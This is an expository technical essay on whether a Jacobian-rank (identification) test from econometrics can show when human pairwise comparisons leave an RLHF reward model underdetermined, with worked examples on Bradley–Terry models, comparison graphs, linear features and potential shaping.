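# Can a Jacobian-rank test show when a reward model is underdetermined by human preference data?

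## Reward models, moment conditions and what identification means

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores responses or behaviour. To train it, developers show human annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. They then adjust the model's scores to make those picks likely. Developers use the scores to train a language model further, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

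More than one scoring function may explain the same set of choices. Economists call this the identification problem, and they encountered it long ago when trying to infer demand curves or people's utilities from data. For the generalized method of moments (GMM), a large family of estimators, the usual check is the rank of a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. The question here is whether that check can show when human comparisons leave a reward model underdetermined.

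### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

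*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes how a reward model is fitted. A language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A final layer computes a single score as a weighted sum of these features, with weights $\eta$. If only $\eta$ is trained, choosing it to make the observed picks as probable as possible is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the reward becomes a nonlinear function of a very large number of parameters.

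Developers use the trained reward model in two main ways. In policy optimisation, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model to raise its expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference version. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both methods search for high scores, and Liu and colleagues point out that such a search can concentrate on outputs where the reward model is wrong, including outputs that were rare or absent in the comparison data. Two reward models that agree on every pair the annotators saw may disagree badly on those outputs.

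The method predates chatbots. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the version for agents acting in an environment. People compare short fragments of the agent's recent behaviour, the procedure refits the reward and trains the agent on it, and the cycle repeats. This repetition matters for identification because each round changes which comparisons exist.

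Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies the fitting step as a binary logit. The survey traces its history from Daniel McFadden's logit model of choice in the 1970s, through John Rust's models of choices made over time, to methods that infer rewards from observed behaviour, and finally to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the economists' version, each option has a utility with a systematic part and a random part, and people choose the option with the higher total. A suitable distribution for the random part yields the logistic formula. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes standard reward modelling as maximum likelihood under such a random utility model. What econometricians know about identification in logit models therefore applies more or less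 directly to a reward that is linear in fixed features, but it is harder to say how much of it applies to a deep network.

### The generalized method of moments, with one parameter and with two

GMM starts from moment conditions, which are equations in which some function of the data and the parameters averages to zero at the true parameters. Hansen (2007) writes in *Generalized Method of Moments Estimation* that GMM is popular partly because a researcher can use it without specifying the full process that generates the data.

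Take a single parameter $\theta$, the percentage by which an extra year of schooling raises wages. Comparing people with more and less schooling misleads, because ability affects both schooling and pay. Stock, Wright and Yogo, in *A Survey of Weak Instruments and Weak Identification*, recount how Angrist and Krueger got around this in 1991 by using the quarter of the year in which people were born. School-leaving laws make birth date affect schooling slightly, and birth date should have nothing to do with ability. Let $Z$ mark the quarter of birth, $X$ years of schooling and $Y$ the logarithm of the wage, each measured from its average. If birth date affects wages only through schooling, then

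$$E\big[Z\,(Y - \theta X)\big] = 0.$$

GMM replaces the population average with the sample average and solves for $\theta$. With more conditions than parameters, there is generally no exact solution, so the estimator minimises a weighted quadratic form in the sample conditions, $\hat g(\theta)'\hat W \hat g(\theta)$.

The derivative of the condition with respect to $\theta$ is $-E[ZX]$, and the closer it is to zero, the more a given error in the data shifts the estimate of $\theta$. For example, suppose people born late in the year had two more years of schooling and earned 20% more. Then $\theta$ is 10% per year, and an error of half a percentage point in the wage gap shifts the estimate by a quarter of a point. Now suppose the schooling gap is a tenth of a year and the wage gap is 1%. The estimate is still 10%, but the same error shifts it by five points. If the schooling gap is zero, the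 derivative is zero and every value of $\theta$ satisfies the condition.

With $p$ parameters and $m$ conditions, the derivatives form an $m \times p$ matrix $G$, the Jacobian. Its rank is the number of independent directions in parameter space that move the conditions, to first order. *Repairing Locally Misspecified GMM* (2026) states the standard assumption that $G$ has rank $p$ at the true parameters, so every small parameter change moves at least one condition. When the rank is lower, there is a null direction, a change in the parameters that leaves the conditions unchanged to first order. For a parameter step of length one, the largest singular value of $G$ is the most the conditions can move to first order and, when $m \ge p$, the smallest is the least they can move. If the smallest is zero, $G$ has rank below $p$.

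A toy reward makes this concrete. Let it have two weights, $\theta_1$ on accuracy and $\theta_2$ on politeness, with true values 2 and 1. Annotators compare pairs in which one response is better by one unit on both counts. Under Bradley–Terry the log odds of their picks equal $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 3$, and that sum is all anyone can learn. Weights of 1 and 2 fit exactly as well. Add a second kind of pair, better by one unit of accuracy and 1.01 units of politeness, and there are two equations:

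$$\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 3, \qquad \theta_1 + 1.01\,\theta_2 = 3.01.$$

The coefficient matrix now has rank two and the solution is unique, but the singular values are about 2.005 and 0.005. If sampling noise turns 3.01 into 3.02, the solution changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2). That noise amounts to a change of less than 0.05 percentage points in how often annotators pick the better response.

Hansen and Sargent derive the general form of this effect in *GMM Estimation*. In large samples, the estimation error is approximately the inverse of the derivative matrix times the sampling noise in the moment conditions. The approximation requires the inverse to exist, and the inverse magnifies the noise when the derivative matrix has a small singular value.

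### Kinds of identification

Econometricians have over two dozen terms for identification. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, organises them around whether someone who knew the whole population behind the data would also know the parameter. Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if both are compatible with the same population. Observationally equivalent rewards therefore imply the same distribution of choices, so collecting more of the same data cannot separate them.

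The simplest case of underdetermination is a constant shift, since adding 10 to every reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Rawat gives a small example in which an operator either keeps or replaces an engine. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing. Inverting direct preference optimisation recovers rewards of 0.2391 and −1.2609, which have the wrong levels but the correct gap of 1.5. At high mileage, the recovered levels are off by a different amount, but the gap is again correct.

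Whether this is a defect depends on how the rewards will be used. Lewbel calls a restriction that picks one member of such a family a free normalisation if the quantities of interest do not depend on which member it picks. Fixing the level of rewards within each prompt is free for someone who only compares responses to that prompt. The plain logit sets the scale of rewards by fixing the spread of the random part of utility. But some reward models also give each annotator a reliability parameter $\beta$ that multiplies the reward, and then doubling every reward and halving every $\beta$ changes nothing observable.

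A parameter $\theta$ is globally identified when only one value satisfies the moment conditions. For example, if the only condition is $m(\theta)=0$ and $m$ is strictly increasing, there can be only one solution. Local identification is weaker, requiring only that no other solution lie close to the true one. The condition $\theta^2 = 4$ identifies $\theta$ locally but not globally, since 2 and −2 both satisfy it, though knowing the sign of $\theta$ would rule one of them out. A parameter is set identified when the data exclude some values but leave more than one possible. In one of Lewbel's examples, a researcher observes only the share of household budgets spent on food and wants to know the share spent on clothing. If households spend an average of 30% on food, the average share spent on clothing is between 0% and 70%.

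Under weak identification, by contrast, the parameter is identified in principle, but the function the estimator optimises is nearly flat in some direction, which makes the usual standard errors and confidence intervals unreliable. The schooling study is the standard example. It had at least 329,000 observations, yet when Bound, Jaeger and Baker replaced each person's true quarter of birth with a random one, some specifications gave similar estimates with similar standard errors. Random birth quarters contain no information about schooling, so neither set of results deserved much trust.

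Lewbel calls weak identification purely a finite-sample problem that disappears once the sample is large enough. Stock and colleagues say it is not useful to think of it as a small-sample problem, but I don't think they really disagree with Lewbel.

If the schooling gap is above zero, a large enough sample will estimate $\theta$ precisely, but a third of a million people can still be too few. Identification can also be weak for some combinations of parameters and not for others. *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) allows for this by assuming a separate identification strength for each combination. In the toy reward, the sum of the two weights is easy to learn, but the split between them is not.

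### What a rank diagnostic would have to catch

A reward model can be untrustworthy for three separate reasons, and a rank diagnostic bears on only two of them.

Several rewards may fit even infinite data. This happens with the toy reward when the data contain only one kind of pair. A million more such comparisons would sharpen the estimate of $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ but would not show how the sum divides between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Determining that requires a different kind of comparison or an outside assumption.

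In other cases, only one reward fits, but the data contain too little information to find it. The toy reward with the 1.01 pairs is an example. More of the same data would eventually be enough, but far fewer pairs would be needed if they differed only in accuracy. Lopsided comparisons make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues use the Fisher information (a measure of how sharply the likelihood responds to each parameter direction) to show that a pair whose outcome is nearly certain contributes little.

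The remaining possibility is that the assumed choice model is wrong. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists two accounts of how people compare fragments of behaviour. In the partial-return model, they add up the rewards within each fragment. In the regret model, they judge how far each fragment falls short of the best available behaviour. If one model is fitted when people follow the other, the estimate may be unique and precise but still wrong. Pooling annotators who disagree has a similar effect. Given varied enough comparisons, fitting a linear reward to their mixed choices produces a single compromise, even if no annotator holds that view, and the Jacobian has full rank. Passing the rank test is therefore no evidence against this kind of error.

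Given a fitted reward and its comparison data, the diagnostic only searches for parameter changes that leave the predicted choices the same or almost the same. Such a change is worth reporting if it alters a reward contrast, the difference between the rewards of two specified options, that somebody intends to rely on. No published study appears to have run a formal econometric rank test on a neural reward model, so the evidence for or against the diagnostic has to come from related results.

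A false alarm is a warning about a harmless direction. The constant shift causes some false alarms, and neural networks cause many more because different parameter settings can compute the same function. A rank check can also flag a parameter that is identified. For example, the condition $(\theta - 2)^3 = 0$ has only the solution $\theta = 2$, but its derivative there is zero, so the check flags $\theta$.

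A miss occurs when the test fails to flag a direction that matters. The condition $\theta^2 = 4$ has a nonzero derivative at $\theta = 2$, so the test detects no problem there, even though −2 is also a solution. Sampling noise can cause misses too. An estimated Jacobian will rarely have a singular value of exactly zero even when the true Jacobian does, so any test needs a threshold below which it treats a singular value as zero.

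That rule cannot be universal. Stock and colleagues define instruments (variables like quarter of birth) as weak relative to a purpose. With five instruments, their strength measure must exceed 5.82 to keep the bias of a common estimator below 10% of the bias from ignoring the problem. It must exceed 9.20 to keep a nominal 5% test from rejecting a true hypothesis more than 15% of the time, so a strength of 7 is adequate for the first purpose but not the second.

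Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which would make many ambiguities about the size of rewards harmless. This is right for best-of-N sampling, because any order-preserving transformation of the rewards selects the same response. It is less convincing for policy optimisation with a drift penalty, because the optimal policy weights each response by $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Stretching the rewards then changes the trained model's behaviour even if the ranking stays fixed. A null direction that is harmless when a developer only reranks outputs can therefore be a real defect when the developer trains on the scores.

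## The Jacobian of a preference-trained reward model

Looking for null directions requires moment conditions, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies them directly. Let $z$ be a compared pair, meaning a prompt with two responses. Write $\Delta r_\theta(z)$ for the first response's reward minus the second's, and let $c$ equal 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. If the model is correct and $\theta_0$ holds the true parameters, then

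$$E\big[c-\sigma(\Delta r_{\theta_0}(z)) \,\big|\, z\big]=0.$$

Among many annotators judging the same pair, the share who pick the first response equals its predicted probability.

### Deriving the matrix

The equation holds for each pair, so it still holds on average after multiplication by any function $h(z)$ of the pair. If $h$ returns $m$ numbers, the result is $m$ moment conditions:

$$E\big[h(z)\,\big(c-\sigma(\Delta r_\theta(z))\big)\big]=0.$$

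With $h=1$, the average prediction has to match the average pick and nothing more. If $h$ is 1 for pairs whose first response is longer and 0 for the rest, the predictions have to be right on average within that group. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives the Jacobian

$$G=-E\big[h\,\sigma'(\Delta r_\theta)\,\nabla\Delta r_\theta^{\top}\big],\qquad \sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma).$$

The row $\sigma'\nabla\Delta r^{\top}$ is the gradient of the choice probability. The weight $\sigma'$ peaks at 0.25 when the two rewards are equal and falls towards zero as the gap between them grows. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the same row to update a reward model with a Kalman filter, which revises an estimate as each observation arrives.

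One choice of $h$ stands out. The log-likelihood of a single pick is $c\log\sigma(\Delta r)+(1-c)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta r))$, and its derivative is $(c-\sigma(\Delta r))\nabla\Delta r$. Setting $h=\nabla\Delta r$ therefore reproduces the first-order conditions of maximum likelihood. Because this $h$ depends on $\theta$, differentiating produces a second term, $E[(c-\sigma)\nabla^2\Delta r]$. At $\theta_0$ that term vanishes, since $c-\sigma$ averages zero for every pair. With $p$ for the true choice probability, what remains is

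$$G=-E\big[p(1-p)\,\nabla\Delta r\,\nabla\Delta r^{\top}\big]=-\mathcal I(\theta_0),$$

minus the Fisher information. If annotators do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the second term can survive for a nonlinear reward, and the Jacobian is then no longer minus this matrix.

Now take any direction $v$ in parameter space. Then

$$v^{\top}\mathcal I v=E\big[p(1-p)\,(v^{\top}\nabla\Delta r)^2\big].$$

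If rewards are finite, $p(1-p)$ is positive, so this average is zero only if $v^{\top}\nabla\Delta r=0$ on almost every compared pair. The matrix $\mathcal I$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so $\mathcal Iv=0$ exactly when $v^{\top}\mathcal Iv=0$. A direction is therefore null exactly when moving along it leaves the reward difference unchanged to first order on almost every compared pair.

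Changing $h$ cannot remove such a direction, because $v^{\top}\nabla\Delta r=0$ makes $Gv=0$ for every $h$. A poor choice of $h$ can, however, add spurious ones. For example, if there are two weights to estimate, $h=1$ gives only one equation, however varied the pairs are. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the information matrix for rewards that are linear in fixed features. The statement for general $h$ is a short GMM-style calculation, not a published theorem about reward models.

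### What a null direction can mean

Some null directions only reflect redundant parameters. Suppose a reward is $\theta_1\theta_2\phi(x,y)$, with a single feature $\phi$. Doubling $\theta_1$ and halving $\theta_2$ leaves every score unchanged, so the data cannot determine the two weights separately. This ambiguity is harmless because the reward depends only on their product.

Others are the familiar constant shifts, one for each prompt if annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two rewards that differ by some $f(x)$ as equivalent and proves that each such class has exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, where $\pi$ is a language model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference version. Direct preference optimisation thus fixes the constants by a normalisation. They would still matter to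 someone who kept every answer scoring above 2, because the threshold would mean something different for each prompt. (When rewards accrue token by token, there is a larger family of invisible changes called potential shaping, as *From r to Q* (2024) shows.)

The dangerous null directions change reward differences that the data never test. For example, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that if the comparison data leave out some possible responses, direct preference optimisation has many solutions, and some of them put arbitrarily little probability on the responses that annotators saw. The loss depends only on how the sampled responses compare with one another, so probability can move from all of them to unseen responses without changing the loss.

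The trade-off between reward size and annotator reliability does not fit neatly into any of these. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), an attention parameter $\beta$ multiplies the reward gap $\Delta$, and when both are unknown, the information matrix from one comparison has rank at most one. Although $\beta$ looks redundant, moving along the null direction also rescales the rewards, which matters to a developer who trains on the scores.

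To sort null directions, one can compute the reward change $v^{\top}\nabla r(x,y)$ over a pool of responses that includes some outside the training pairs. If the change is zero everywhere, the direction reflects a redundant parameter. If it is equal for all responses to a prompt, the direction reflects a prompt constant. Any other direction alters some reward contrast. However, a numerical routine returns an arbitrary basis for the null directions, and each basis vector may mix all three kinds, so it is probably better to start from the contrast. If $g$ is the gradient of a reward contrast, the data identify that contrast, to first order, exactly when $g$ is orthogonal to every null direction. The estimated contrast then has approximate variance $g^{\top}\mathcal I^{\dagger}g/n$ after $n$ comparisons, where $\mathcal I^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, an inverse that leaves out the null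 directions.

### Four responses and a thin bridge

Take four responses, A, B, C and D, with equal true rewards, and give each its own reward parameter. Annotators make 10,000 comparisons of A with B, 10,000 of C with D, and $m$ of B with C. Every pick is a coin flip, so $p(1-p)=1/4$. The total information matrix is

$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}10{,}000&-10{,}000&0&0\\-10{,}000&10{,}000+m&-m&0\\0&-m&10{,}000+m&-10{,}000\\0&0&-10{,}000&10{,}000\end{pmatrix}.$$

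Each row sums to zero, so adding the same constant to all four rewards is always a null direction. At $m=0$ the matrix has a second zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector $(1,1,-1,-1)$, because raising A and B together relative to C and D changes neither the A–B nor the C–D comparisons. A single B–C comparison removes this second null direction, so the rank is three for every $m>0$, which is the maximum possible because the constant shift is always null.

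The precision of the B–C contrast is another matter. Its standard error is $\sqrt{4/m}$, while that of A–B is $\sqrt{4/10{,}000}=0.02$ for any $m$.

| B–C comparisons | Second-smallest eigenvalue | Standard error of B–C | Chance that all B–C picks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not identified | – |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.2% |
| 400 | 98 | 0.10 | practically zero |

At $m=4$, two standard errors either side of zero cover gaps from −2 to 2, or a 12% to 88% chance that B beats C. The other 20,000 comparisons do not narrow this range. A best-of-N procedure that chooses among all four responses would therefore decide between the two groups largely on the basis of four comparisons.

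Even the standard error of 1.0 understates the uncertainty, because the estimate is not normally distributed. Only the four B–C picks bear on the B–C gap, so its maximum-likelihood estimate can take just five values. It is 0 after a two–two split, which happens 37.5% of the time, and plus or minus 1.10 after a three–one split, which happens half the time. If all four picks agree, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the estimate is infinite.

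The rank in this example depends only on which pairs the annotators compared. An auditor could compute it from the list of pairs, without a statistical test, before the annotators made any choices. Sampling error affects the weights $p(1-p)$ and, in a nonlinear model, the gradients.

### Comparison graphs

The same matrix describes any number of items. Draw a node for each response and an edge for each pair that annotators compared. Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, writes the second-derivative matrix of the loss as

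$$\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^{\top},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons of $i$ with $j$ and $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This is a graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how strongly edges tie the nodes together. It has one zero eigenvalue for each connected piece of the graph. The second-smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_2$, called the algebraic connectivity, is positive exactly when the graph is in one piece.

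Chen also uses an electrical analogy for the precision of a contrast. Each edge is a wire with conductance $n_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$. The effective resistance between two nodes is the voltage difference needed to drive one unit of current between them, and it equals the large-sample variance of their reward contrast. Resistances in series add, so at $m=4$ the A–D contrast has variance $0.0004+1+0.0004$, nearly all of it from the bridge. Parallel paths lower the resistance. If annotators also compared A with D four times, current from B to C would have a second route, and the standard error of B–C would fall from 1.0 to about 0.71. Four more B–C comparisons would have about the same effect. When two large groups are well measured internally, it hardly matters which of their members annotators compare between the groups.

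Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* how estimation error depends on the shape of the comparison graph. For $d$ items and $n$ comparisons spread evenly over the edges, the worst-case total squared error is of order $d^2/n$ if annotators compare every pair, or compare one central item with all the others. The error lies between orders $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ for a chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, and for a barbell, in which one edge joins two fully compared groups. With 100 items, ignoring constant factors, a chain or barbell would need between 100 and 10,000 times as many comparisons as the first two designs for the same accuracy. These two graphs also produced the largest errors in the paper's simulations.

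Shah and colleagues also show that if errors are weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, the best possible rate is $d/n$ for every connected graph. This is more worrying for anyone who validates reward models on held-out comparisons, because the weighted error is close to prediction error on new comparisons of the same kind. A model with a badly estimated bridge can therefore score as well on held-out data as one without. In the four-response example, B–C pairs make up 0.02% of the comparisons at $m=4$, and they would make up about the same share of a random test set.

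Turning resistance into a guarantee when the number of items grows took longer. Chen showed that the error for each pair comes close to the lower limit set by its resistance, but under conditions on the graph that are awkward to check. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, removed those conditions in October 2026. For $N$ items with a bounded range of rewards, they bound every pairwise error at once by a constant times

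$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log N}+\frac{(\log N)^2}{\lambda_2},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance, provided that $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log N)^2$. A stronger condition, that $\lambda_2^2R_{ij}$ grow faster than $(\log N)^4$, makes the estimated contrast approximately normal with variance $R_{ij}$. Ordinary confidence intervals are then justified for that pair, though perhaps not for others in the same data.

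*Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026) bounds the error in every item's reward by roughly $(\log N)^{3/2}/\sqrt{\lambda_2}$, where $\lambda_2$ is computed from the comparison counts alone. Adding comparisons can only improve this bound. It also holds when an adversary chooses further pairs to compare after seeing the first outcomes. This is reassuring for training loops that collect comparisons in rounds, although these loops also keep adding new responses.

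Neither theorem supplies a cutoff for an audit, because both leave their constants unspecified, but they help in choosing which quantity to check. A small $\lambda_2$ is a sign that some contrast is poorly measured, while effective resistance applies to the specific contrast of interest. In the four-response example, $\lambda_2$ is small even though A–B is very well measured.

### When the estimate is infinite

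Even if the Jacobian has full rank in the population, a sample may not give a finite estimate. Ford showed in 1957 that a finite estimate exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. When all four B–C picks favour C, the comparison graph is still connected, but nothing in {A, B} has beaten anything in {C, D}. The likelihood then keeps rising, without reaching a maximum, as the rewards of C and D increase relative to those of A and B.

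Ford's condition depends on outcomes, so it can't be checked before the data are collected. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a condition on the design and the true rewards. If the second-smallest eigenvalue of the total information is at least $2\log d$, where $d$ is the number of items, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt d$. The four-response example would need $m$ of about 12 to meet this condition, but the bound would be $2/\sqrt4=1$, which guarantees nothing. The true failure rate at $m=12$ is 0.05%. With 10,000 items, the bound is 2%.

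*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* traces a flaw in direct preference optimisation to the Bradley–Terry maximum-likelihood estimate, which is not always unique. The training loss can then have several minimisers, only one of which has the required linear relation to the true reward. The paper proposes a different preference model whose estimate is always unique. That seems drastic when the cause is a missing comparison, because any unique estimate must then come from the model's assumptions.

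Lopsided choices weaken an edge even when there are many comparisons. The weight $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for equal rewards, 0.045 for a gap of 3 and 0.0066 for a gap of 5. If the true B–C gap were 5, the standard error from 400 comparisons would be 0.61 instead of 0.10, and there would be a 7% chance that all 400 picks agreed. Inattention also weakens an edge. In the model of *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, halving the attention parameter reduces the maximum information from a single label about the reward gap to a quarter.

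Near-unanimity also distorts the diagnostic. After unanimous picks, the fitted gap tends to infinity and the fitted $p(1-p)$ tends to zero. An information matrix computed at the fitted values then has an extra eigenvalue near zero, although the population matrix has full rank. This eigenvalue correctly reflects that the size of the gap is unknown, but the direction of the gap may still be clear. For example, 400 picks out of 400 for C leave little doubt that C is the better response.

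### Linear features

Giving each response its own parameter describes language-model training poorly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, which used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models. In reward modelling, $N$ responses often come with only $N/2$ comparisons, and each response appears once. The comparison graph then consists of $N/2$ disconnected pairs, so its Laplacian has $N/2$ zero eigenvalues. Only shared features can link one pair to another.

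With a linear reward $r=\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, the gradient $\nabla\Delta r$ is the feature difference $\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$, and the information matrix is a weighted sum of its outer products. Since the weights are positive, its rank equals that of the unweighted matrix

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2}\big)\big(\phi_{i1}-\phi_{i2}\big)^{\top},$$

usually called the covariance of feature differences. With 4,096 features, full rank takes at least 4,096 comparisons whose differences point in independent directions. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ becomes the graph Laplacian when each response has its own indicator feature.

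In the example with four responses and no B–C comparisons, suppose the only feature is length, with values 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D. Every comparison now measures the same weight, so the previously unidentified B–C contrast has a standard error of 0.014. Now suppose we add a second feature that is 0 for A and B, which are poems, and 1 for C and D, which are code. No compared pair differs on this feature, so its weight is a null direction and the B–C contrast is unidentified again. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code provides no basis for comparing scores between the two.

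The Jacobian's rank depends on the feature map as much as on the human judgements. This is a weakness of the diagnostic, because a coarse set of features can give full rank by leaving out distinctions that the data don't cover.

For a given feature map, Zhu and colleagues bound the estimation error in a norm weighted by $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant:

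$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, $B$ is an assumed limit on the size of the weights, and $\gamma$ is a constant that shrinks as the possible rewards spread out. Along a null direction, $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ contributes nothing to the left-hand side, so the inequality limits the error only to a multiple of $B$, which was assumed rather than learned from the data. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, has a similar effect in training. It makes the fitted solution unique but adds no information about preferences, so a rank check must use the matrix without the penalty.

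Zhu and colleagues also illustrate why contrasts are a better target than individual rewards, using two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the weight on the first feature is a null direction. The uncertainty about either response's own reward therefore grows without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. Subtracting one response's features from both, which amounts to estimating the contrast, keeps the uncertainty bounded.

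Weakly tested contrasts can also lead to bad decisions. In a four-action problem that Zhu and colleagues construct, always taking the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any number of comparisons $n > 1$. A pessimistic rule, which marks down actions that the data cover poorly, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This is a worst case built for a proof, so it does not show how often real reward models fail this way.

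Researchers already use the information matrix to choose which comparisons to label. Shen and colleagues apply it to the last layer of a neural reward model and choose batches that maximise its determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a batch that leaves some direction untested scores zero. They compared eight selection methods on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and two methods of this kind gave the best and most stable results. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved efficiency further. If these comparisons connect all the prompts, they also leave only one overall constant free, rather than one per prompt. The experiments are good evidence that the matrix is practical to compute and useful for choosing labels, but not that a small eigenvalue predicts a bad reward.

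Who supplies the extra labels matters too. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies the case where a language model judges the selected pairs. Selection changes the mix of comparisons, so judging errors that cancelled out over the original mix may no longer cancel. A developer who fills every gap in the matrix this way could reach full rank but still learn a reward biased towards the judge's mistakes.

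## Which rewards comparisons cannot tell apart

The Jacobian describes small changes around one set of parameter values. Theorems about unlimited data describe every reward, near or far, that implies the same choices. These theorems assume something about how people choose, and much of the remaining ambiguity lies in that assumption.

### Ambiguity and tolerance

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes a source of data as a function $f$ that takes the true reward $R$ and returns everything that unlimited data of that kind would reveal. For noisy comparisons, $f(R)$ is the full list of choice probabilities. Rewards with the same $f(R)$ are observationally equivalent and form a class.

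A use of the reward is a second function $g$. It might return the behaviour that is optimal under $R$, or the response that best-of-N sampling selects. The data are sufficient for the use if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

The use then tolerates the ambiguity, because every reward that fits the data gives the same result.

The theorems concern an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$ earns $R(s,a,s')$, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A trajectory begins in a permitted starting state and continues indefinitely. A fragment is any finite stretch of behaviour. The return of either is its discounted sum of rewards. Annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to returns instead of rewards, with the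 difference in returns multiplied by a known noise parameter $\beta$.

If annotators compare fragments of every kind, including empty ones, their choice probabilities determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If people prefer the step with probability $p$, its reward must be $\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In practice, nobody asks annotators to compare a step with an empty fragment, so this result is closer to an upper limit on what comparisons can reveal than a description of real data.

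### Potential shaping

Comparisons of full trajectories leave more open. Assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with zero for states in which the task has ended. Potential shaping changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of full trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any change to the reward on transitions that the agent can never reach. If annotators only compare trajectories with the same starting state, the potential can also differ between starting states, which is the trajectory version of the constant added per prompt.

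For example, an agent might reach its goal directly, earning 2.6, or through a halfway point, earning 0 for the first step and 4 for the second. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, the returns are 2.6 and $0.9\times4=3.6$, so annotators prefer the detour 73% of the time. If the halfway point is given a potential of 2, the two steps of the detour earn $0.9\times2=1.8$ and $4-2=2$, so the return is still $1.8+0.9\times2=3.6$. Comparing the direct step with only the first step of the detour would reveal the change, because annotators would prefer the direct step 93% of the time under the original reward and 69% under the shaped one.

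This example has three unknown step rewards, but full trajectories supply only one equation, so the Jacobian has rank one and two null directions. Both null directions are potential shaping. One changes the potential of the halfway point and the other that of the start, and neither can change which behaviour is optimal while $\gamma$ stays the same. A developer who only wants the best route can therefore ignore the low rank if $\gamma$ is fixed. The low rank matters if the developer later lowers $\gamma$ to 0.5, because the original reward then favours the direct route by 2.6 to 2.0, while the shaped reward favours the detour by 2.8 to 2.6.

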